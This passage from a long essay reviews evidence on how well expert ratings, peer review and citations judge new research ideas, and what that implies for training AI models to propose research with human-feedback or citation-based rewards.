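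These examples are stronger evidence against using accuracy as a reward than for using human ratings. Most doctors in Farr's London also believed in bad air and would presumably have rated proposals about it highly. Lord Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of his day, said the ether was the one thing in physics he was sure of. An AI agent that could run its own experiments might also avoid Farr's problem by testing the water itself.

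### Taste as a community's verdict

One response to Kelvin is to rely on collective rather than individual judgement. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. It draws on the philosopher David Hume's argument that people's preferences differ but a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. It also cites Kant's idea that taste involves considering how others would judge, not just consulting one's own preferences.

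In science, they argue, the community gives its verdict by using and extending some work and ignoring the rest. Citations are the most convenient record of this. They define the potential impact of a paper p as all the citations it can expect to receive:

$$I(p)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[c_t(p)\big]$$

Here $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations in year t after publication. A model has good judgement if, given two papers from the same field and time, it can usually pick the one with the larger I.

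Learning from citations is meant to improve on RLHF, where one person's preference may not reflect the community's, and on verifiable rewards, which don't work for an untested idea. Citations already exist in huge numbers, and Tong and colleagues used them to build 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. They trained one model to predict which paper in a pair had more citations, then used its choices to reward a second model for proposing ideas. The first model got better at predicting citations, which suggests that citations follow patterns consistent enough to learn.

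A citation is partly a grounded signal, because researchers often cite a paper after trying to use it. But the second model's reward is only a forecast of how the community would receive an idea that nobody has tried. It too is a prejudgement, though it comes from a model trained on what happened to earlier ideas.

The forecast also depends on how long the developers wait before counting citations. Suppose a fashionable paper gets 50 citations a year for two years and then none, while a deeper one gets 3 a year for sixty years. After five years the fashionable paper leads by 100 to 15, and the deeper one doesn't overtake it until year 34. The formula would rank the deeper paper higher, but training has to use the citations accumulated so far, and some important papers aren't recognised for decades.

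Hume also wanted his critics to have long practice, wide experience and no prejudice, and he was impressed that readers still admired Homer after two thousand years. A citation count, by contrast, includes everyone who publishes, whether or not they read the paper carefully. It also preserves any mistake that a whole field shares, such as the belief among physicists in 1890 that the ether existed.

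### Leaving the choice of goal to people

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They leave judgements of novelty and value to human researchers, who set the goal and its constraints, and they train the model only to plan the study. They compare this to an apprenticeship, in which an advisor sets a broad goal and criticises the student's plan before any experiment starts.

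The researchers would ideally reward a plan by carrying it out. But medicine has no simulator good enough for this, and testing a half-trained model's plans on patients would be unethical. Even in machine learning, where experiments run on a computer, AI agents at the time struggled to carry them out.

Goel and colleagues used a language model to extract a research goal and a ten-item rubric from each of thousands of published papers. The model being trained wrote plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of the original model graded them. An item counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and having no overlooked flaws. The rubric score was the fraction of items satisfied. Only the grader saw the rubric, so that grading a plan would be easier than writing one. Machine learning experts preferred the trained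 model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals.

The weakness is that a rubric can exist only if somebody has already solved the problem. One goal in the dataset is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some items in its rubric repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. Another calls for a trial-and-error method, which isn't in the goal and probably comes from the published solution. A plan that reached the goal by a different method would get no credit for that item, even if its method was better.

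Still, much of research is pursuing goals somebody has already chosen, and a good planner would help with that. It could have helped Le Verrier plan the search for Neptune and, equally well, the search for Vulcan, a planet that turned out not to exist. Astronomers would still have had to decide which search was worth the telescope time.

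## How well experts rate new research ideas before and after they are tried

Astronomers in the 1850s had only a few cases, like Neptune and Vulcan, to show them how far to trust their early judgement. Research on language models offers many more because experiments often take weeks rather than decades. A group at Stanford University asked experts to rate research proposals, paid other researchers to carry some of them out, and then asked reviewers to rate the results.

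### Blind ratings of proposals

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from people with ideas from a language model. All the ideas were about prompting, which means changing the instructions a model receives to get better answers. A prompting project needs little computing equipment, and one person can finish it in a few months.

Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each wrote one proposal within ten days, for $300 and a chance at a $1,000 bonus. An AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a proposal on the same topic as each human one. The system looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, which left about 200, and ranked those in a tournament. Si, the lead author, also picked 49 AI ideas by hand to see whether a person would choose better than the system's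 ranking. Seventeen of these were also in the set the system chose.

Human and AI writing differ in style, so another language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and Si checked that the human ideas kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

Seventy-nine reviewers then wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. They spent an average of 32 minutes on each review and gave scores from 1 to 10. The human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, the AI ideas 5.64, and the hand-picked AI ideas 5.81. Because reviews of the same idea aren't independent and some reviewers are more generous than others, Si and colleagues repeated the test, first counting each idea as one data point and then each reviewer. The AI lead on novelty was statistically significant every time. The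 AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but chance could easily explain both differences.

The human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea after joining the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI ideas were the top few from a pool of about 200.

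The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two random halves, used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same measure gives 66.0% and 71.9% for reviews at two large machine learning conferences, where reviewers see finished papers.

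Reviewers' overall scores for the ideas correlated with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with their scores for feasibility (0.10).

### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas; 19 ideas came from humans and 24 from AI. Each researcher chose topics they knew and received a random idea from one of those topics, so nobody could pick the more promising ideas. They each spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers, who again didn't know which ideas came from the AI system, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews.

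| Mean score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Experts predicted effectiveness in the "before" columns and judged it from the actual experiments in the "after" columns. The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.05 points on novelty, 1.76 on excitement and 1.88 on effectiveness, while the human ideas' scores changed by less than 0.1 points on each. Overall scores fell for both groups, by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ideas.

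The AI ideas' lead before the experiments was statistically significant on every measure, and so was the difference in how far the two groups' scores fell. The AI ideas scored lower afterwards, but that gap was not significant if each project counts as one data point. It becomes significant on everything except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. So the study gives good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that they ended up worse.

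A larger study could settle this. If the overall scores of finished projects vary about as much as those of the proposals did, comparing 19 projects with 24 can reliably detect a difference of about 1.1 points or more, but the observed difference was 0.56. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.56 would take roughly 80 projects per group, or about 16,000 hours of skilled work.

Chance in which ideas were selected may explain part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out were forecast to score 6.00 on effectiveness, compared with an average of about 5.5 for the full AI sets, while the 19 human ideas were forecast to score slightly below the average for their set. Scores that are high by chance tend to fall when measured again. Even if these differences were entirely due to chance, they would account for only about 0.75 of the 1.83-point difference between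 the two groups' changes in effectiveness, and for almost none of the difference in novelty.

The written reviews suggest a simpler explanation, which is that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. One thought an AI idea exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". After the experiments were run, nearly all the reviewers discussed the measured performance, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that had hardly come up before.

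Some proposals also included work that wasn't feasible. An AI idea called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" included a study with native speakers and cultural experts, which one reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out replaced them with an AI judge, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. Researchers made the same kind of change to six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving out those six didn't change the study's conclusions.

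The drop in novelty ratings is harder to explain, because a method that fails is no less new. Writing a full paper may have exposed similarities to earlier work, or disappointing results may have led reviewers to rate everything lower. The study provides no way to tell which explanation is right. Either way, at least one of the two novelty ratings partly measured something other than novelty.

### What a reward model would have learned

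Nobody trained a reward model on these ratings, but the scores allow a rough estimate of what one would have learned. If the novelty scores follow a bell curve, a random AI idea from the 2024 study scores higher than a random human one about 66% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward about 0.65 points higher for the AI idea. The AI ideas had no lead in novelty after the experiments, so a model trained on the earlier ratings would have given them a higher reward for novelty than the later ratings justified.

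The reward model would be given only the text of a proposal, not who wrote it. It would learn which features of the text went with high scores, and an ambitious study with native speakers may well be one of them. A language model can propose such a study without having to carry it out. Since feasibility barely affected the overall scores, training on them would have done little to make the reward model score impractical proposals lower.

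Even among ideas from the same source, Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between an idea's scores before and after the experiments. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the proposals reviewers first found most exciting tended to be rated less exciting after they were tried.

The later ratings also came from people, so the result counts against prejudgement but leaves open whether human feedback on finished work could train a model well. Collecting such feedback is slow because the ideas must first be carried out. At 100 hours an idea, carrying out one for each of the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data would take one person more than 1,600 years of full-time work. Si and colleagues suggest a less laborious substitute, which is to train a model on the results of past papers to predict whether a new idea will work. Its predictions,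 like forecasts of citations, would still be prejudgements.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, report a related problem with judging ideas by their text. Their blind test used 26 pairs, each containing the version of an idea that its authors had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. A judge who read only the final text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and being able to look up other papers didn't prevent this. The sample is small, and an untested version could sometimes really be better, but a policy can produce rewrites far faster than anyone can test them.

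### Copied ideas that looked new

The reviewers in the 2024 study judged whether ideas were new, but nobody told them to suspect copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume AI-written research documents were plagiarised and look for the sources.

The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them as new proposals, using the Stanford group's published code. Another four were examples that the Stanford group had released, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates research from idea to write-up. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted both scores as plagiarism and wrote to the source papers' authors to check.

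The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a 4 or a 5, and the source authors confirmed 12 of these (24% of all 50). The other six remain unverified because their source authors couldn't be reached. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

One of the confirmed copies was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an AI proposal for estimating the uncertainty of a language model's answers. It matched a 2023 paper part by part but used different names. For example, it used "resonance graph" for the paper's weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how strongly items are connected). The proposal was one of the four examples from the Stanford study, whose reviewers had missed the match. For a second of the four, the source paper's authors also confirmed copying.

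A competent reviewer could miss this because searching for "resonance graph" won't lead to a paper that never uses the term. One earlier paper can prove that an idea is old, but to be sure it is new, a reviewer would have to rule out every relevant paper in about half an hour. Even so, 80 of the Stanford reviewers' 298 reviews linked to earlier work as a reason for doubting an idea's novelty.

Tests with software also suggest that finding the source is the hard part. Gupta and Pruthi had OpenAI's GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. When GPT-4o was given a copy and its source together, it recognised the copying 89% of the time. When it had to find the source with an academic search engine, the figure fell to 68.5%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies they tested.

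People told to look for plagiarism may find too much of it, and the source authors lowered four of the experts' scores by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi also recruited the experts through their own professional networks and let most of them choose which three of five proposals to examine. Most seriously, the study included no human proposals. Researchers also reinvent methods and forget to cite them, so it isn't clear that 24% is worse than the human rate. Whatever the human rate is, the figure matters for training, because raters who can't find the source may reward a renamed old method as highly as a new one.

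### Six thousand comparisons

The Stanford reviewers gave scores, while RLHF usually relies on choices between two outputs. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 such choices from 105 computer science researchers. Each of 24 AI systems received the titles and abstracts of the works cited in a real paper and had to propose a new method. The researchers then compared two proposals at a time without knowing which systems had written them. The question about overall quality asked which idea they would rather invest time and resources in, which is close to a definition of research taste.

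When two researchers judged the same pair, they agreed 56.8% of the time on overall quality and 54.4% on novelty. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6, which indicates much stronger agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is hard to reconcile with the percentages, because 57% agreement on a two-way choice would normally give an alpha closer to 0.15.

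The ranking of the systems was nevertheless very stable. When Chen and colleagues recalculated it from random halves of the panel, the results correlated at 0.98 with the original. Thousands of noisy choices can thus produce a precise ranking of what the panel prefers, but because nobody carried out the proposals, the ranking does not show whether the preferred ideas would work.

The panel seems to have preferred detail. Across the systems, overall quality ratings tracked specificity ratings especially closely. The best-rated systems wrote full proposals with formulas, algorithms and plans for experiments, and the worst-rated ones wrote something more like an abstract. Detail makes a plan easier to carry out, but language models can produce it easily, and adding a formula to an idea doesn't make it any newer. Length mattered less. Between similarly rated systems, the longer proposal won 55.8%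 of the comparisons on overall quality and 52.8% on novelty.

Across the 24 systems, average ratings on all five criteria, including novelty and feasibility, correlated above 0.95. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that one general reasoning ability underlies all five. It could also be a halo effect, in which people who like a proposal rate it highly on everything. The correlations would probably be lower between individual ideas. In the 2024 study, where each data point was a single idea or review, novelty and feasibility were almost unrelated.

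A more basic problem with the novelty ratings is that the researchers had to judge novelty from the supplied abstracts and their own knowledge, without looking up other papers. They could easily have missed a disguised copy like the "resonance graph". A reward model trained on their choices would learn to score ideas by how new they sound to a computer scientist, which is related to how new they are but not the same.

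### Judges who had already worked on the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used judges who knew the problem far better. They gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that were still unpublished, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review its output. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was prepared for. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for experiments.

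The authors thought the agent's initial hypotheses were reasonable, interesting and close to their own early approaches. They rejected both finished papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. As in the Stanford follow-up, experts thought much better of the ideas before they were tried than after.

But here the agent also did the experiments, so a paper could be bad even if its idea was good. The engineering went well, but the agent was weak at deciding what to do when an early test failed. It tended to drop an idea after a poor result on a small or artificial dataset. In the run on tables of data, it rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and never went back to them, although it had 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which one reviewing author called "a huge leap". The other wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it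 discarded each one".

Deciding whether a failed test is a reason to give up or to run a better test takes research taste, and that decision comes after the proposal stage. A rater who sees only the proposal can't judge it, so RLHF on proposals would give a model no feedback on this part of the work. Raters could in principle compare decisions made halfway through a project, but they would first have to understand the project.

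Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have judged a different approach harshly. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement. They published the reviews so others can check them. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, though it found a better dataset. The team couldn't test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in this kind of research.

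The submissions also included no good AI paper. The authors could tell that the agent's work was bad, but the study doesn't show whether they would have recognised a good answer that was very different from their own.

### One field, and mostly average raters

All of this evidence comes from computer science, and the comparison of ratings before and after the experiments comes only from prompting research. There is little theory for predicting which prompting methods will work, so experts in that field may be unusually bad at forecasting. Chemists can rule out some proposals because they break known laws, and mathematicians can sometimes see from a sketch that a proof will work. Early ratings might be more reliable in those fields, but researchers would need to repeat the Stanford group's experiment there to find out.

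Chen and colleagues also tried their comparisons in biology and physics, with four experts in each field, and again nobody carried out the ideas. Two biologists judging the same pair of ideas agreed on novelty 50% of the time and two physicists 62.5%, but with so few experts the difference may be due to chance.

Average ratings can also hide individual reviewers who judge ideas well. Each reviewer in the 2024 study rated between two and seven ideas, far too few to show whether any reviewer could reliably predict which projects would succeed. If such people exist, a reward model trained only on their choices might do much better than one trained on everyone's. To find them, researchers would have to ask many people to forecast the same projects and then wait for the results.

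## How well science's own reviewers and citations pick out new work

Review scores and citations are both human feedback on research, and developers have begun to train models on citations. Reviewers score a paper before a conference or journal accepts it, when nobody yet knows what it will lead to. Citations accumulate over the following decades, but a citation count includes everyone who mentions the paper, whether to build on it, to criticise it or out of habit.

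### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014, it sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, that year's programme chairs, ran the experiment and describe the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that both committees reviewed, both accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%), so each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Many researchers were shocked, although the median guess on a public forecasting site beforehand had been about 30% disagreement.

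The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, which is the source of Leike's figure of 77% agreement. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees split on 203 papers (23.0%). Committees accepting the same number of papers at random would have split on 35.1%, so the real committees disagreed about a third less often than they would have by chance. Again, a different committee would have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

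Some of these splits mean little because the papers were borderline. When the conference later asked the senior researchers overseeing the reviews about the disputed papers, they said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. If near misses count as agreement, the disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0%.

The committees also disagreed about the papers they admired most. One picked 29 papers to highlight with a talk and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Of the 51 papers that at least one committee wanted to highlight, the other committee rejected 26 outright. The choice of highlights depends partly on how many people a paper will interest, which may be more a matter of opinion than whether it is sound. Still, a model meant to make discoveries needs a reward that is higher for excellent work than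 for good work, and the reviewers were worst at making that distinction.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, is the closest thing to a recent replication. It covers ICLR, another large machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. ICLR didn't send papers to two committees, so Huang fitted a statistical model to 134,912 public reviews and used it to simulate a second committee. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years, even though submissions grew about 24-fold.

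These estimates are probably a little low. For committees of four, Huang's method gives 21.9%, while the 2021 experiment found 26.6% after excluding withdrawn papers. One likely reason is that the reviewers had read each other's comments and moved closer together before giving the scores that were made public. In the model, that agreement counts as a sign of the paper's quality.

### How much of a score is opinion

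Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a reviewer's score reflects the paper. They split the score that reviewer j gives paper i into three parts:

$$y_{ij}=f_i+b_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here f is the part of the score that all the paper's reviewers share, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε is the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. A fit to about 6,000 scores gave f, b and ε variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. The pairwise comparisons in RLHF would remove b, because a generous reviewer is generous to both papers. But b makes up only about 9% of the total variance, and half of the rest is personal opinion.

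Averaging over several reviewers should cancel much of that opinion. With three independent reviewers on each committee, the model implies a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, between the two committees' average scores. The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for one reviewer against another. The shortfall suggests that reviewers on the same committee shared some of their errors, perhaps because they had discussed the paper. In 2021, discussion did little to increase agreement between separate committees, whose average scores had a correlation of 0.575 in the initial reviews and 0.586 in the final ones.

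### Review scores and later citations

Reviewers could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would always agree if both chose the papers with the longest reference lists. So seven years after the conference, they checked how often other researchers had cited the papers.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

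The figure for accepted papers understates how well the reviewers judged, because nearly all accepted papers have high scores and a correlation shrinks when scores hardly vary. Height similarly predicts little about success among professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall. But a model trained on such scores would face the same problem once it could write competent papers, because it would then have to improve within the narrow range at the top.

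The reviewers also said whether each paper might have a major impact, and how confident they were in their own review. The impact rating correlated with citations at 0.16, and confidence at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence correlates with citations because clear writing makes reviewers feel sure of their judgement and also makes a paper easier to cite. If so, a reward model that learned to predict citations might partly be learning to recognise clear prose.

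Peer review looks somewhat better in other fields. In *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (2011), Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues followed 507 submissions and found that the papers the journal published were later cited at 1.6 times the average rate, compared with 1.1 times for those that appeared elsewhere. In *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* (2010), Bornmann and Daniel used later citations to judge a leading chemistry journal's decisions and counted 78% of its acceptances as correct. Both studies may overstate the reviewers' skill, however, because appearing in a well-known journal itself attracts citations.

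### Do reviewers mark down unfamiliar ideas?

Silver and Sutton's ceiling depends on raters sharing a prejudice against good new strategies. The best evidence for such a prejudice comes from *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), who helped to run a grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 established scientists scored about 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact. The applicants and the scientists scoring their proposals did not know each other's names.

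A librarian tagged each proposal with keywords from a standard medical vocabulary. A proposal's novelty was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of the biomedical literature. In a straight-line fit, reviewers' scores were about 2.7 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, after adjusting for topic, length, the author's publication record and other features. Most of the effect came from the most novel fifth. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the reviewers' scores.

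The evaluators may have been right to give very novel proposals lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators to proposals at random, but they couldn't assign novelty at random, and they had no measure of how good the proposals were. They acknowledge that very novel proposals might turn out worse on average, but they favour the explanation that experts misjudge ideas outside what they know.

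By contrast, *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found that journals were more likely to accept the more novel manuscripts. The study covered submissions to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and to 47 physics journals, and rated a manuscript as more novel if other papers rarely cited the same journals together. The journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts overall, and the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth.

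Editors were responsible for most of this preference. The outside reviewers were close to neutral overall, though at the physics journals they were 5.8 points more likely to recommend the most novel papers than the least novel. Among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors at *Cell* accepted the most novel 18.1 points more often than the least novel. Papers whose references were mostly familiar combinations also did 19.9 points better than the least conventional ones, so the best strategy was to put something unusual into an otherwise conventional paper.

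Many rejected papers are missing from these data because Teplitskiy and colleagues usually calculated novelty from the published version, which excluded papers that were never published. They could use only 6,785 of the physics publisher's 44,350 submissions, and about half of *Cell*'s rejections are missing. If unusual papers are more likely to remain unpublished after a rejection, the data make novelty look safer than it is. They think a severe bias is unlikely because the pattern held for a set of *Cell* manuscripts whose original versions they had.

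The two findings may both be right, because the grant evaluators saw only proposals while the journals saw results. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Gross and Bergstrom in which this difference is enough to explain both. A reviewer might give a surprising claim a 10% chance of being true. A proposal contains little that could change the reviewer's mind, so a safer project looks better. A finished paper might report a result that is thirty times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The reviewer's estimate then rises to 77%, and the paper is exciting because the claim had seemed so unlikely.

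This reviewer is unbiased and makes no mistake at either stage. But only about ten in every hundred proposals of this kind are right, so a rater who always prefers the project more likely to work will train a model to stop making them, including the ten that would have succeeded. Asking raters which project has the higher expected value might help, if they can estimate how much the ten successes would be worth.

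The findings also depend on how researchers measure novelty. The Stanford reviewers of AI and human proposals gave higher overall scores to the ideas they considered novel, so they seem to like novelty even before there are results. But they were rating how new an idea seemed to them, while Boudreau and colleagues counted new pairs of keywords, which a reviewer may not notice or may find odd. Counts of new keyword or journal pairs don't measure new ideas directly, since a dull paper can cite two journals that nobody has cited together before.

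### Recognition that comes late

Citations might correct for reviewers' caution, because they keep accumulating after people have tried to use a paper. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tested this on just over a million articles from 2001. They counted an article as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier article had paired, giving more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11% of articles did this, and Wang and colleagues called the top 1% in each field highly novel.

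Over 14 years, the highly novel articles had 40% higher odds than comparable ordinary ones of reaching the most-cited 1% in their field, or roughly a 1.4% chance instead of 1%. In the first three years, however, they were less likely than ordinary articles to be among the most cited, and the moderately novel ones had no clear advantage until at least the ninth year. A reward model trained on citations from the first two or three years would therefore learn to give highly novel work lower scores. It would learn to score that work slightly higher if it were trained on 14 years of citations.

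The extra citations also came from other fields. Highly novel articles were no more likely than others to become highly cited in their own field, and they appeared in journals with impact factors (average citations per article) 18% lower. On this evidence, a developer who recruits specialists to rate ideas in their own field would be choosing the people slowest to see the value of unusual work.

Some papers wait much longer than 14 years. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for ones that researchers ignored at first and cited heavily later. Their index compares a paper's actual citations in each year, $c_t$, with a straight line $\ell_t$ from its citations in the year of publication to those in its peak year, $t_m$:

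$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max\{1,c_t\}}$$

A paper whose citations grow steadily up to the peak scores 0. A paper that gets no citations for ten years and then 20 in a single year scores 90. If the 20 citations come after fifty years instead, it scores 490. The scores form a continuous range with a small number of very high values, so papers don't divide neatly into ordinary ones and ones recognized late.

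Among the 15 papers with the highest scores, the shortest wait before citations took off was 46 years and the median was 67. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few, took off in 2002. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete took off in 1994. For about 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own field.

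These delays don't always mean that the original readers misjudged the paper. Hummers and Offeman published a recipe for making graphite oxide in 1958, and its citations took off in 2007, a few years after physicists isolated graphene, when chemists wanted ways to make it in bulk. Pearson's method is tedious by hand but easy on a computer. Physicists argued about the Einstein paper as soon as it came out, but few needed to cite it until they began using the effect it describes in experiments and technology.

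Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports that a paper's chance of late recognition falls steeply the longer researchers have completely ignored it. Citation records also can't be used to identify good ideas that everyone has overlooked so far.

### What more ratings can fix

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether raters' errors are random or shared. Suppose one of two ideas is better and each rater picks it 60% of the time, independently of the others. A perfectly reliable comparison would carry one bit of information. This one carries

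$$1+0.6\log_2 0.6+0.4\log_2 0.4\approx 0.03\ \text{bits}$$

That is very little, but it adds up. A majority of 101 such raters picks the better idea about 98% of the time.

If a shared dislike of unfamiliar work means that each rater picks the better idea only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 raters is right about 2% of the time. Each comparison still provides 0.03 bits of information, because anyone who knew about the dislike could reverse the verdict. But no one could detect the dislike from the votes alone, because about 60 raters would choose one idea and about 40 the other whether each rater was right 40% or 60% of the time.

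Real ratings are probably a mixture of the two cases, which makes the problem harder to notice. Say the raters are right 65% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs, and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the better idea is the unfamiliar one. The chance that the majority is right is then:

| Raters per pair | Ordinary pairs | Pairs where the better idea is unfamiliar | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
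| 1 | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 85% | 25% | 73% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 2% | 80% |

Adding raters raises overall accuracy from 60% to 80%, where it levels off, but the better unfamiliar ideas do worse and worse. A developer hoping for discoveries most wants to find those ideas. A reward model has much the same effect even with one rating per pair, because it averages over many similar pairs.

Collecting more ratings can therefore average out the random part of the disagreement at NeurIPS, but this means paying many experts to read the same work. It can't remove a shared tendency to score novel work lower, and Boudreau and colleagues make the same point about averaging the scores of grant evaluators. One of their suggestions is to show evaluators an objective measure of each proposal's novelty. A developer could likewise add a bonus to the reward for unfamiliar ideas, but choosing the size of the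 bonus requires knowing how often such ideas succeed. The developer would have to learn that by trying some, including ones that the raters dislike. In the simple case above, where 101 raters are right either 98% or 2% of the time, the outcomes of five or six ideas would be enough to tell which.

Collecting more ratings doesn't shorten the delays either. A poll of a thousand chemists in 1958 would have shown precisely what chemists thought of graphite oxide then, but not what they would think of it later. Researchers can wait for the later verdict or train a model to forecast it from older papers, but the forecast assumes that future surprises will resemble past ones.

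Removing the noise from reviewing also has a drawback. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes are better, because then no type of paper is rejected every time. *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces of physics, as too removed from reality, and he published it elsewhere. At least 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 also appeared in other venues. A model trained against a single reward model doesn't get these second chances, because the reward model will score the same idea just as badly each time.

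## What models trained on ratings of research have achieved

Since 2024, several groups have trained language models to propose research, using rewards based on people's ratings, citations or published papers. The trained models' proposals usually beat those of the original models, but in most comparisons the judge was another language model. Hardly anyone has carried out the proposals.

### Training on one person's taste

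In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closest to ordinary RLHF. They collected ratings from two PhD researchers and trained a separate idea generator for each. They wanted each generator to produce ideas that its researcher would like, so they trained it to learn that researcher's taste instead of averaging out the differences as noise.

The ideas came from five language models, ranging from the small Qwen3-8B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model wrote one idea for each of 400 requests that people had submitted to a research platform called Hypogenic AI. Both researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2 by how much they liked them, without knowing which model had written each one. Three other language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) rated the same ideas.

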